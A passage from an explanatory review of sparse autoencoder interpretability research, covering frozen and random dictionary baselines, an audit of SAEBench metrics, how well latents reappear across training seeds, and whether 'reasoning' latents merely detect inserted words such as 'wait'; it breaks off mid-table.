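In February 2026, Anton Korznikov and five colleagues held part of the autoencoder at or near random values, instead of randomising the language model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, they reported that these restricted dictionaries match fully trained ones on interpretation, probing and causal editing. Their detailed results support a weaker claim, that dictionaries with much less freedom to learn still score highly on the usual tests. Fully trained dictionaries did better in most comparisons.

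### Recovering features that are known in advance

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check a dictionary against, so Korznikov and colleagues began with artificial activations. They generated these from 3,200 features that switched on independently and were packed into 100 dimensions. They counted a feature as recovered if at least one latent's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.8 or more with the feature's direction.

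The experiments used four autoencoder designs, which differ mainly in the rule for which latents are active. TopK keeps a fixed number of latents active for every input. BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch, so one input can use more latents than another. JumpReLU activates a latent when its value exceeds a learned threshold. Matryoshka, built here on BatchTopK, trains nested dictionaries together so that the smaller ones can reconstruct the data on their own.

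When some features were much more common than others, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 71 percent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, all of them common ones. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent and the other three recovered almost none.

A dictionary with so few correct features can still reconstruct well because common features contribute most of the variance. Suppose there are 3,200 features, and the nth most common is active 1/n as often as the most common. If all features are equally strong when active, the top 9 percent account for 72 percent of all activity.

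Wrong directions can reconstruct data quite well if there are enough of them. In 100 dimensions, the best of 3,200 random directions typically has a cosine of about 0.35 with any given point, which accounts for 12 percent of the point's squared length. If we then pick the best direction for the remainder and keep repeating this, ten picks would account for roughly 70 percent of the squared length.

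It is unclear why TopK did so much better. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that its simpler way of choosing latents may be more stable on this kind of data. TopK is also the only one of the four that gives every input the same number of active latents, but the experiment doesn't show whether that is the cause.

The artificial data left out correlations between features, which real networks probably have. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, provide a more realistic test. Its standard version has 16,384 features, about two thirds of them arranged in trees, where a feature can be active only if its parent is. Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on it and measured how close the nearest latent came to each true feature, on average:

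| Design | Variance explained, 20 latents active | Average best cosine, 20 active | Variance explained, 100 active | Average best cosine, 100 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

TopK was again clearly ahead, so its lead was not limited to the first data set. The other designs again explained most of the variance, although most of their directions were far from the true ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found a similar failure in Matching Pursuit autoencoders, which choose latents one after another, much like the ten picks above. These autoencoders improved their reconstruction by exploiting the overlap between features, without learning the features themselves.

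### Freezing half of a dictionary

An autoencoder's encoder determines when each latent is active, and its other half, the decoder, holds the latents' directions. Korznikov and colleagues restricted one half at a time on real activations:

- **Frozen decoder**: the directions stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- **Frozen encoder**: a random projection decides when each latent is active, and only the decoder learns.
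- **Soft-frozen decoder**: the encoder learns freely, and each direction may move as long as its cosine with its random starting direction stays at or above 0.8.

They trained BatchTopK and JumpReLU versions on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, using 500 million tokens for each. The Gemma dictionaries had 73,728 latents for activations of 2,304 dimensions. The comparisons below use dictionaries with about 160 latents active at a time.

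The comparison included two tests besides reconstruction and interpretation. One of them, sparse probing, contrasts texts with and without a concept, such as a profession or the sentiment of a review, to find the single latent that best distinguishes them. A probe then classifies new texts using only that latent, and guessing would score 0.5.

The causal editing test, RAVEL, replaces some latent values for one word with those for another. When values for "Tokyo" replace those for "Paris", the model should place Paris in Japan but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same.

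These are the results for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama:

| Dictionary | Variance explained, Gemma | Variance explained, Llama | Probing, Gemma | Probing, Llama | Editing, Gemma | Editing, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.805 | 0.721 | 0.766 | 0.720 | 0.533 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.426 | 0.692 | 0.689 | 0.554 | 0.491 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.424 | 0.638 | 0.713 | 0.641 | 0.492 |
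| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.699 | 0.659 | 0.752 | 0.728 | 0.519 |

The researchers drew the frozen decoder's random directions so that they varied most where real activations vary most. When the directions were spread evenly instead, the variance explained fell to 0.430 on Gemma and 0.268 on Llama.

GPT-4o-mini labelled 200 randomly chosen latents from each dictionary, using up to 15 of the strongest examples for each. In a detection test, it then used each label to predict which of 100 passages activated the latent, when half of them did. The trained dictionary scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.87. With the frozen encoder, only about 30 percent of latents scored above 0.7.

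### How close the baselines come

The abstract gives three pairs of scores, with the baseline first: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretation, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. No single baseline achieved all three baseline scores. The soft-frozen decoder achieved those for interpretation and editing but scored only 0.66 on probing. The frozen decoder achieved the one for probing but scored only 0.55 on editing.

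The soft-frozen decoder is also much less random than its name suggests. Let w be a latent's starting direction and u any direction at right angles to it, both of length one. The latent may move as far as

d = 0.8w + 0.6u

The squared length of d is 0.8² + 0.6² = 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, so training can change the component that contributes 36 percent of it. If u is a real feature of the network, the latent can reach a cosine of 0.6 with that feature. A random direction in 2,304 dimensions would typically reach about 0.02, and the best of 73,728 random directions would reach only about 0.09.

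Korznikov and colleagues chose the limit of 0.8 because trained dictionaries seemed to move very little, which they call "lazy training". In one JumpReLU run, the dictionary explained 80 percent of the variance after a twentieth of training, compared with 86 percent at the end, and most directions had hardly changed. After a tenth of training, most directions had a cosine similarity near 0.8 with their starting directions. The soft-frozen decoder may therefore move about as far as an ordinary decoder does in the first tenth of its training, so it resembles a dictionary stopped early at least as much as a random one.

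Reconstruction can also stop improving while the directions are still changing. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained dictionaries on a small transformer that does modular arithmetic. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, but the directions from separate runs kept becoming more alike for more than 1,000 epochs.

Korznikov and colleagues also calculate that the probability of a given feature lying within reach of any soft-frozen direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This rules out an exact match with an arbitrary feature, but not a cosine of 0.6, which would still count as a failure in their synthetic test, which required at least 0.8. So the result shows that a dictionary can score well on interpretation and editing without closely matching the network's features, but not that random directions do as well as learned ones.

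An appendix to the November 2026 version tests whether the differences are statistically significant. It compares trained dictionaries with five restricted versions of each of the two designs, at two layers of Gemma and one of Llama, giving 30 comparisons for each measure. The trained dictionary was significantly better in all 30 comparisons for variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

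These counts slightly understate how well the baselines did because they include worse choices of random directions and one Llama dictionary that explained none of the variance. The soft-frozen decoder did best, and on Llama it was not significantly worse than the trained dictionary at probing or editing. Of the eight Llama dictionaries with a completely frozen half, six were significantly worse at probing and all eight were significantly worse at editing. But a non-significant difference is not evidence that two dictionaries are equal, especially when scores vary so much between runs. For instance, the trained dictionary's editing score on layer 12 of Gemma had a standard deviation of 0.05.

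The editing scores on Llama are also hard to interpret because the trained dictionary barely improved on doing nothing. An edit that did nothing would never change the intended fact and never disturb the others, so it would score (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. The trained dictionary scored only 0.533 on Llama and 0.512 on layer 19 of Gemma, which is mainly why the baselines come close to it in both places. It clearly worked only on layer 12 of Gemma, where the soft-frozen decoder worked as well and the fully frozen versions scored much lower.

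### Why a random direction can track a concept

The completely frozen dictionaries have probing scores of 0.64 and 0.69, well above chance. Korznikov and colleagues attribute these scores to the size of the dictionary. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by accident, and the probing test selects the one that correlates best.

Even a weak accidental correlation can let a random direction classify texts better than chance. Suppose a concept shifts the activations by eight standard deviations along one direction, with equal noise in every direction. A probe that used this direction, with a threshold halfway between the averages for texts with and without the concept, would almost never misclassify a text. The best of 73,728 random directions has a cosine of about 0.09 with it, so the shift along that random direction is 8 × 0.09 = 0.72 standard deviations.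 A threshold halfway would be 0.36 standard deviations from each group's average and would classify 64 percent of texts correctly.

That is also the frozen encoder's score on Gemma. Unlike the activations in this calculation, though, real ones vary much more along some directions than others, which can make accidental alignment easier. The calculation also shows why the concept has to be in the network already. If the concept shifted the activations by only one standard deviation, the same latent would be right 52 percent of the time.

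Accidental correlation should help the baselines less when a concept takes several latents to describe. When the probe could use five latents instead of one, the gap between the trained dictionary and the best baseline on Gemma grew from 0.03 to 0.05.

This explanation doesn't cover the interpretation scores, because the researchers chose those latents at random and wrote the labels afterwards. Each latent only had to respond to texts with something in common, rather than match a concept chosen in advance. Bolukbasi and colleagues had already found that the texts furthest along a random direction in BERT usually have something in common.

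The resulting labels can be quite abstract. One soft-frozen latent responded to words expressing kindness, and one frozen-encoder latent to the names of sports teams. Latents from randomised language models were mostly much simpler, probably because a trained network's activations already arrange texts by meaning before any dictionary is applied to them. The examples came from the highest-scoring latents, so they don't show how common such labels were.

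### An audit of the benchmarks

In May 2026, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined six measures from SAEBench, the standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders, which Chanin had helped to develop. In one part of the study, Chanin damaged a public dictionary of 16,384 latents for Gemma 2 2B in two ways. The first was to shuffle the decoder, which gave each latent the direction of another. The second was to use random weights in both the encoder and decoder, with a threshold that kept the number of active latents about the same.

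| Benchmark | Trained | Shuffled decoder | Fully random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Sparse probing, larger set of tasks | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Interpretation score | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Causal editing (RAVEL) | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

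In spurious correlation removal, researchers train a probe on biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are men, then ablate the latents most associated with gender and measure how much of the bias disappears. In targeted probe perturbation, they ablate the latents that matter most for recognising one profession and test whether probes for other professions still work.

Shuffling the decoder made no difference to probing or interpretation, because those tests use only the encoder's output. With a frozen decoder, they therefore measure an encoder that was fully trained. The random decoder directions could affect the scores only indirectly, by changing what the encoder learned. The frozen encoder is the proper control for these tests, and it did noticeably worse on both.

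The fully random dictionary scored lower than the trained one on all six benchmarks, though the result for targeted probe perturbation is weak because the gap was only about one and a half times the standard deviation of the trained score. The lower scores are consistent with the frozen baselines, since each of those learned at least one half. But the random dictionary scored surprisingly high on probing. In the version with five latents, it kept about two thirds of the trained dictionary's advantage over guessing. Chanin warns that someone who saw only its scores might take it for a weak but meaningful dictionary.

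To see how much scores vary by chance, Chanin ran each benchmark five times on the same dictionary, which had about 65,000 latents, and changed only the random seed of the test. A difference between two single runs is reliable at the 95 percent level if it exceeds about 3.93 times the standard deviation of such repeats. For probing with one latent, the standard deviation was 0.009 and the threshold was 0.035, which is larger than the headline difference of 0.03 between trained and frozen dictionaries. For interpretation, the threshold was 0.016 with 1,000 latents, but the noise was more than twice as large with 200, the number that Korznikov and colleagues used. It would therefore be hard to establish from single runs of these tests that a frozen dictionary is worse, or that it is just as good.

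Chanin also trained 35 autoencoders, five designs at seven levels of sparsity, on the synthetic data from *SynthSAEBench* and checked whether better scores went with better recovery of the true features. Sparse probing scores generally rose with recovery, with a rank correlation between 0.48 and 0.87 in most versions of the test on features the dictionary had room to learn. But once a dictionary was reasonably good, better recovery hardly changed its score. Probes using 16 latents classified single features with more than 99 percent accuracy on nearly every dictionary, even though the average cosine between latents and their matching true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

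At their standard settings, targeted probe perturbation had a correlation of −0.03 with recovery, and spurious correlation removal had a correlation of 0.65. Spurious correlation removal normally ablates 10 latents, and when it ablated 500, its correlation fell to −0.64. Even with 10 ablated, a perfect dictionary, made from the true features, scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. The two tests on which the soft-frozen decoder did best, interpretation and causal editing, need real language, so Chanin could not check them this way.

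Chanin's dictionaries, which included BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, matched the true features fairly well with the benchmark's recommended settings. Chanin measured recovery by pairing each latent with a different true feature and averaging over the pairs, while Korznikov and colleagues averaged the closest match between true and learned features. Still, the 7 to 9 percent recovery in Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic results is probably not a fixed property of these designs, and would change with the data, the settings and the definition of recovery.

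A useful score should rise as a dictionary learns. Chanin saved 28 checkpoints for each of four quite different autoencoders over 1.5 billion tokens of training on Gemma. With 500 latents ablated, scores for both spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation fell as training went on. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using these two metrics.

The remaining benchmarks could distinguish very different dictionaries but separated similar ones poorly. In a second experiment with four Matryoshka variants, each trained from three seeds, only seven of 34 scores distinguished the variants better than chance. Four of those seven measured reconstruction. The most reliable of the other three was sparse probing on the larger set of 113 tasks, rather than the set of five.

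### The developers' side and a narrower claim

Chanin's audit is the closest thing to a reply from people who develop sparse autoencoders, and it doesn't defend the existing scores. Chanin cites the frozen baselines, along with other evidence of problems, as complementary to the audit. The disagreement is more about what to do next, since Chanin thinks more varied data and better probes can fix the benchmarks, and expects better benchmarks to make better dictionaries possible. *SynthSAEBench* has a similar purpose. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe passing it as a minimum requirement, because a design that can't find features in data built from sparse directions is unlikely to find them in a real language model.

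Korznikov and colleagues have narrowed their claim. In their first abstract, they reported that autoencoders recovered 9 percent of true features, and concluded that autoencoders in their current state do not reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms. In the abstract listed by ICML, a machine learning conference, they report poor recovery for three of four designs and conclude that current metrics are "insufficient to certify" that autoencoders have learned meaningful features. That conclusion doesn't require the baselines to match trained dictionaries exactly, and the evidence supports it well for interpretation scores and single-latent probing. The researchers add that they did not intend to judge sparse autoencoders as a whole, and that a future design that clearly beat their baselines would provide stronger evidence of real learning.

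## Training the same dictionary twice

A sparse autoencoder starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. If a latent reflects something in the network, training the autoencoder again with a different seed should produce that latent again. Paulo and Belrose (2025; ICLR 2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the seed. In the largest model they studied, Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of the latents appeared in both runs. This result undercut the hope that autoencoders could produce a complete list of a model's features, which researchers might use to verify, for example, that the model will never lie.

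### Matching latents from two runs

The order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so researchers match latents by the cosine between their directions. Suppose two runs, A and B, each learn four latents in a space of four dimensions. Run A's latents lie along the axes, so the cosines are just the coordinates of run B's latents:

| | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0 | 0 |
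| B2 | 0 | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0.67 |
| B3 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | −0.33 |
| B4 | 0 | −0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Pairing B1 with A1, B2 with A2 and so on gives 0.96 + 3 × 0.67 ≈ 2.96, and no other pairing gives a higher total. If a match requires a cosine of at least 0.7, only B1 and A1 match, so the runs share a quarter of their latents.

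Paulo and Belrose paired the latents of the two dictionaries twice, once using the encoder's directions and once using the decoder's. They counted a latent as shared only if both pairings agreed and both cosines reached 0.7. Chance matches are practically impossible at that level. In 768 dimensions, the best of 32,768 random directions typically has a cosine of about 0.15 with a given latent. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, checked this by rotating one dictionary at random, which preserves the angles within it. After the rotation, no latent had a match above 0.7. The matches between the original dictionaries also responded to the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match.

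A match is therefore good evidence that two runs found the same thing, but the lack of one is harder to interpret, because a cosine of 0.67 counts as unmatched even though it is far above chance.

### How much two runs share

The main experiment trained TopK dictionaries of 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia 160M. Both runs saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and they shared 42 percent of their latents. (A blog post from EleutherAI, where Paulo and Belrose work, gives 53 percent for what appears to be the same comparison.) The 30 percent figure for Llama comes from a dictionary of about 131,000 latents. With nine runs on Pythia, about 35 percent of a run's latents still had no match in any of the other eight.

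Many of the unmatched latents had good labels, so a high interpretation score does not guarantee that a latent will reappear in another run. One unmatched latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 on detection. Its closest available partner in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to fragments of words.

Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries and in those with more latents active at a time, and more overlap after longer training. The design also mattered. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured this on layer 7 of GPT-2, using dictionaries of 16,384 latents. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries with different seeds and calculated how often each latent of one run reappeared in the other 95. They called a latent stable if it reappeared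 in at least 95 percent of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 percent. Their comparison of designs includes these results:

| Design | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The older ReLU design is the most reproducible but reconstructs the activations worst. Reproducibility alone is a poor reason to choose a dictionary, because a method that always returned the same useless directions would be perfectly reproducible.

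These percentages can vary widely within a single model. In layer 4 of GPT-2, the unstable share fell from 21.9 to 8.8 percent when the dictionary grew fourfold, while in layer 7 of Pythia 160M it rose from 6.2 to 46.8 percent. Results also differ between two studies of the same layer of Pythia 70M. Lim and colleagues found that 64 percent of latents had a match in both of two other runs when 64 latents were active at a time. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) reports matches for less than 10 percent, using dictionaries twice as large. Training length may explain part of this gap. Among the latents that Lim and colleagues could classify as stable or unstable, 15 percent were stable after 50 million tokens and 76 percent after a billion.

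Jedryszek and Crook also tried to improve reproducibility by penalising large weights. This raised the share of active latents that met the strict test from under 2 percent to about 35 percent. But roughly 90 percent of the latents died (their weights collapsed during training), so the number of shared latents rose only from at most about 330 to about 600. The researchers suspect that training a smaller dictionary would have given much of the same benefit, but they did not test this.

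### Why a larger dictionary does not settle the matter

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that increasing a dictionary's size creates another problem, even though a large enough dictionary might contain all the different latents found across runs. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and made of parts that cannot be divided further.

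Researchers trained dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents on GPT-2 and added latents from larger dictionaries to smaller ones. Some of these latents improved the reconstruction, which showed that the smaller dictionaries were incomplete. For example, the dictionary of 1,536 latents had a latent for "make sure", while the closest latents in the dictionary of 768 had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to it.

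The larger dictionaries had the opposite fault of merging concepts that could stay separate. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six latents can describe a blue square with two of them, "blue" and "square". A dictionary of nine can give each combination its own latent and describe the blue square with one. The L1 penalty is lower for the second solution. If "blue" and "square" are at right angles and each has strength 1, the penalty for using both is 1 + 1 = 2. Their sum has length √2, so the penalty for a single "blue square" latent is about 1.41. The reconstruction is identical, but the dictionary no longer shows that colour and shape are separate.

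To look for such combinations in a real model, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given the labels of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked that latent's own label from five options 73 percent of the time. The four wrong labels came from random latents, which made the task fairly easy. The second autoencoder also explained only 55 percent of the variance in the directions. Even when a direction can be split this way, the network may not assemble it from those parts.

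Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives the correct set of units. Their evidence is much more about size than about random seed. Across dictionaries of the same size, 94 percent of latents had close matches, probably because these were ReLU dictionaries with an L1 penalty and the matching used only decoder directions.

### Missing latents and shared subspaces

When a latent fails to reappear, the second dictionary may have missed the part of the activations that the latent captured, or it may represent that part with different directions. The earlier example shows the second possibility. A2, A3 and A4 have no match in run B, but they span the same three-dimensional subspace as B2, B3 and B4. For instance, A2 equals (2 × B2 + 2 × B3 − B4)/3.

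Gerasimov and colleagues found signs that unstable latents in GPT-2 tend to occupy the same region in each run. The main directions of one run's unstable latents could be used to reconstruct another run's unstable latents nearly as well as that run's own main directions. A classifier trained to recognise unstable latents by their directions in one run also worked about equally well on another.

That region is large, however. By a measure called effective rank, the unstable latents use about 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for an equal number of stable latents. Even a random 500-dimensional subspace would contain about 65 percent of the squared length of a typical direction. Agreement between subspaces this large therefore means little. It is more informative for smaller subspaces made of only the leading directions.

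The researchers also built artificial data with 80 features pointing in all directions of a 32-dimensional space and another 20 confined to a plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Crowding features into a small subspace can therefore make latents unstable, though Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't prove this is the cause of every unstable latent in a real model.

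Unstable latents were also active less often than stable ones, on 0.18 percent of tokens compared with 0.44 percent. To compensate, the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the stable latents still did much more damage to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions.

The labels differed too. Unstable latents often had labels about spelling, such as "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words". Stable ones more often had labels about phrases or meaning, such as words related to peace and calmness. Among labels with good detection scores, "substring" appeared in 38.9 percent of those for unstable latents and 11.3 percent of those for stable ones. GPT-5 could distinguish the two groups with 88 percent accuracy using the labels alone, although the test had only 100 labels.

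Reproducibility also distinguished a trained model from a random one, which interpretation scores had failed to do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply.

### More data

Longer training reduces instability only up to a point. In the GPT-2 experiments, the unstable share fell early in training and then levelled off at about 8 percent after 10 billion tokens.

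*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. For a BatchTopK dictionary on Gemma 2 2B, the share of latents with a strict match in the large run rose from 2 to 17 to 29 percent. Reconstruction settled much earlier than the individual latents, as Liu had found with a small transformer, and was already very close to the large run's at 25 million tokens.

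They also prove that two runs will converge on the same latents if there is enough data, if training finds the best solution, and if all the best solutions contain the same latents. The theorem assumes this last condition, which is called identifiability. If several different dictionaries are equally good, two runs can still learn different ones, however much data they use.

The experiment is probably weak evidence about the effect of changing the random seed. In two of the three matched pairs printed in the paper, the latent has the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless both runs started from the same random weights. A shared start would make matching easier, so the percentages may be higher than they would be with different seeds.

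Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every dictionary in the original Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. They think an earlier report of matching latents across layers likely depended on that shared seed.

### What a second run can support

The claim that a model has a latent for legal citations is about one direction, and that direction should reappear when the dictionary is trained again from different starting weights. If it does, it was not an accident of one set of starting weights, but it could still come from something both runs share, such as the training text or the sparsity penalty. A "blue square" latent, for example, might well reappear in every large dictionary.

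A claim about a subspace can hold after retraining even when the individual latents do not reappear, but it is much less specific. For example, it might locate information about how words begin without justifying a separate name for each direction in the subspace.

Researchers can test claims about a model's behaviour directly on new text. If they predict that removing a latent will make the model worse at Arabic, they can check this even if no other run contains the latent. They can then use a second run to check whether the prediction depends on one particular dictionary. Ghosh and colleagues found that probing with a single latent worked about as well in their smaller runs as in the large one, although few latents matched. This is weak evidence that such predictions carry over to other runs, because partly random dictionaries also do well on the same test.

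Variation between runs may be harmless for some purposes. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, and Leask and colleagues suggest trying several sizes and keeping whichever suits the task. If researchers use a latent only to form a hypothesis, which they then test on new data by other means, it doesn't matter whether another seed would have led them to the same one. A second run may even help by giving them more hypotheses to test.

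This defence does not cover conclusions drawn from a latent's absence, because a dictionary with no latent for deception might have had one if trained from another seed. The defence also depends on researchers reporting every run, because each retraining gives them more chances to find the concept they expected. At 42 percent overlap, retraining a dictionary of 32,768 latents yields about 19,000 that the first run lacked.

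Retraining also takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues tried to predict from one run which latents would reappear. A classifier using six simple statistics ranked a stable latent above an unstable one 87 percent of the time. The best single predictor was how close a latent's direction was to its ten nearest neighbours. Latents with close neighbours were the most reproducible, though the researchers had expected isolated ones to be.

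## Reasoning features that respond to single words

A latent that reappears in every training run can still have the wrong label, especially if the label names something abstract that usually occurs alongside something simpler. In 2025, several groups reported latents or directions for aspects of language models' reasoning, including uncertainty, reflection and backtracking. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined latents that are more active on reasoning than on other text. In most of the models they tested, the majority of these latents responded to a few inserted words, and none of those they examined further met their definition of a reasoning feature.

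### Latents for doubt and reflection

Reasoning models are language models that learn to write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. The traces of DeepSeek-R1, an open model, contain many words such as "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively". In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* (2026, first released in March 2025), Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues treated such words as signs that the model is reasoning at that point, and looked for latents active around them.

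They compared R1's traces with ordinary worked solutions to the same problems and chose ten words, mainly ones that were much more common in the traces. They then trained a dictionary of 65,536 latents on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a smaller model with reasoning abilities distilled from R1, and ranked the latents by this score:

ReasonScore = (share of activity near the ten words) × H^0.7 − (share of activity elsewhere)

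The first share is the latent's average activity near the ten words (from two tokens before a word to three tokens after it), divided by the total for all latents. The second share is the same quantity for all other tokens. H measures how evenly the latent responds to the ten words, from 0 if it responds to only one to 1 if it responds equally to all ten. A latent that responded to a single word would therefore score zero at best. One that responded equally to two words would have H = log 2 / log 10 ≈ 0.30 and would keep 43 percent of its first term.

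The researchers read examples for the top 200 latents and kept 46 that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection. All the examples came from one reasoning dataset, so they couldn't show whether the latents also respond to ordinary text.

Galichin and colleagues then steered the model by adding each latent's direction to the activations at twice the latent's maximum strength. On MATH-500, a set of maths problems, nine of the 46 latents raised accuracy by at least half a percentage point, 29 made little difference or lowered it slightly, and eight lowered it by up to 4 points. The researchers tested the best nine further. One raised the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 53.3 to 66.7 percent. Another made the traces 14 to 21 percent longer, depending on the benchmark. In their example, where the model converts the point (0, 3) to polar coordinates, steering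 lengthened the trace from about 1,500 to 2,000 tokens. The model added that it had "covered all the bases", but its answer was the same. The researchers took these results as causal evidence that the latents produce reasoning behaviour.

The gains are less impressive than they look. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the best result among several latents amounts to four more correct answers. The researchers also used MATH-500 both to choose the nine latents and to evaluate them. They compared steering only with no steering, so steering in another direction with the same strength might have had a similar effect.

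In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mark the sentences in which distilled DeepSeek models backtracked, expressed uncertainty or tested an example. For each behaviour, they computed a direction by averaging the activations at those sentences and subtracting the overall average. They did not use a dictionary, although Ma and colleagues list their study with others that did. Adding a behaviour's direction made it more common on 50 new tasks, and subtracting the direction made it less common. This shows that the directions can control how a trace reads, but not that they represent a step of reasoning.

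*How Does Chain of Thought Think?* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, July 2025) compared two prompts for the same school maths problem, one with three examples solved step by step and one with only the problem. The researchers found the latents whose activity differed most between the prompts and copied their values from the run with examples into the run without them. In Pythia 2.8B, this made the correct answer more likely, but copying randomly chosen latents often worked better than copying the top-ranked ones. Only one prompt had examples, so the latents may reflect the presence of examples rather than reasoning.

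Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*, by an interpretability company, reports latents for backtracking and similar behaviours in the full-size DeepSeek-R1.

### How contrastive selection finds a word

Ma and colleagues studied the most common way of choosing such latents, contrastive selection. They took 1,000 texts with reasoning and 1,000 without, cut into pieces of 64 tokens, and recorded each latent's highest activation in each text. They then calculated Cohen's d, a standard measure of the difference between two groups:

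d = (mean on reasoning text − mean on other text) / s

Here s is the pooled standard deviation, roughly the typical spread within each group. By convention, a d of 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The researchers ranked all latents by d and kept the top 100 as candidates.

A latent that only detects "wait" can have a large Cohen's d between reasoning texts and other texts. Suppose its activation is 1 if a text contains "wait" and 0 otherwise, and that 40 percent of the reasoning texts and 2 percent of the others contain the word. The mean activations are 0.40 and 0.02, and the pooled standard deviation is √((0.40 × 0.60 + 0.02 × 0.98)/2) ≈ 0.36, so d = 0.38/0.36 ≈ 1.05.

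In the study's main experiments, the average d of the top 100 ranged from 0.68 to 1.04, so the word detector would be a strong candidate. A single latent with a d in this range may still be unreliable at recognising reasoning. For one set of candidates with an average d of 0.83, a randomly chosen reasoning text activated the latent more than a randomly chosen other text only about two thirds of the time.

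### Inserting words into ordinary text

Ma and colleagues set three criteria for a genuine reasoning feature:

- It is reliably active on text that involves reasoning and much less active on other text.
- It does not respond to other text just because that text contains phrases typical of reasoning, such as "therefore" or "let us consider".
- It stays active when someone rewrites the reasoning in different words without changing the logic.

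Contrastive selection addresses only the first. To test the second, the researchers found the tokens on which each candidate was most active, on average, in the reasoning texts. They then inserted three of these tokens into ordinary text, at the start, spread throughout or in place of other words. For example, adding "wait", "but" and "let" to the start of "The museum opens at nine" would turn it into "Wait but let the museum opens at nine". They also tried inserting two- and three-token sequences, and tokens together with the words that usually precede them. For each candidate, they calculated d between the altered and original texts and kept the largest effect across these methods.

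The main experiments covered three layers each of Gemma 3 4B and Gemma 3 12B, and one layer of the distilled DeepSeek model. They tested each layer with two sets of reasoning texts, one of hard maths problems and one of general questions, for a total of 14 configurations. An appendix adds three older models, including two from the Gemma 2 family.

| Effect of inserted words | Average share of candidates, 14 main configurations | Range, main configurations | Range, Gemma 2 models |
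|---|---|---|---|
| Large (d of 0.8 or more) | 44% | 23–66% | 1–8% |
| Medium (0.5 to 0.8) | 12% | 6–16% | 4–18% |
| Small (0.2 to 0.5) | 18% | 14–25% | 29–36% |
| Negligible | 26% | 10–55% | 44–57% |

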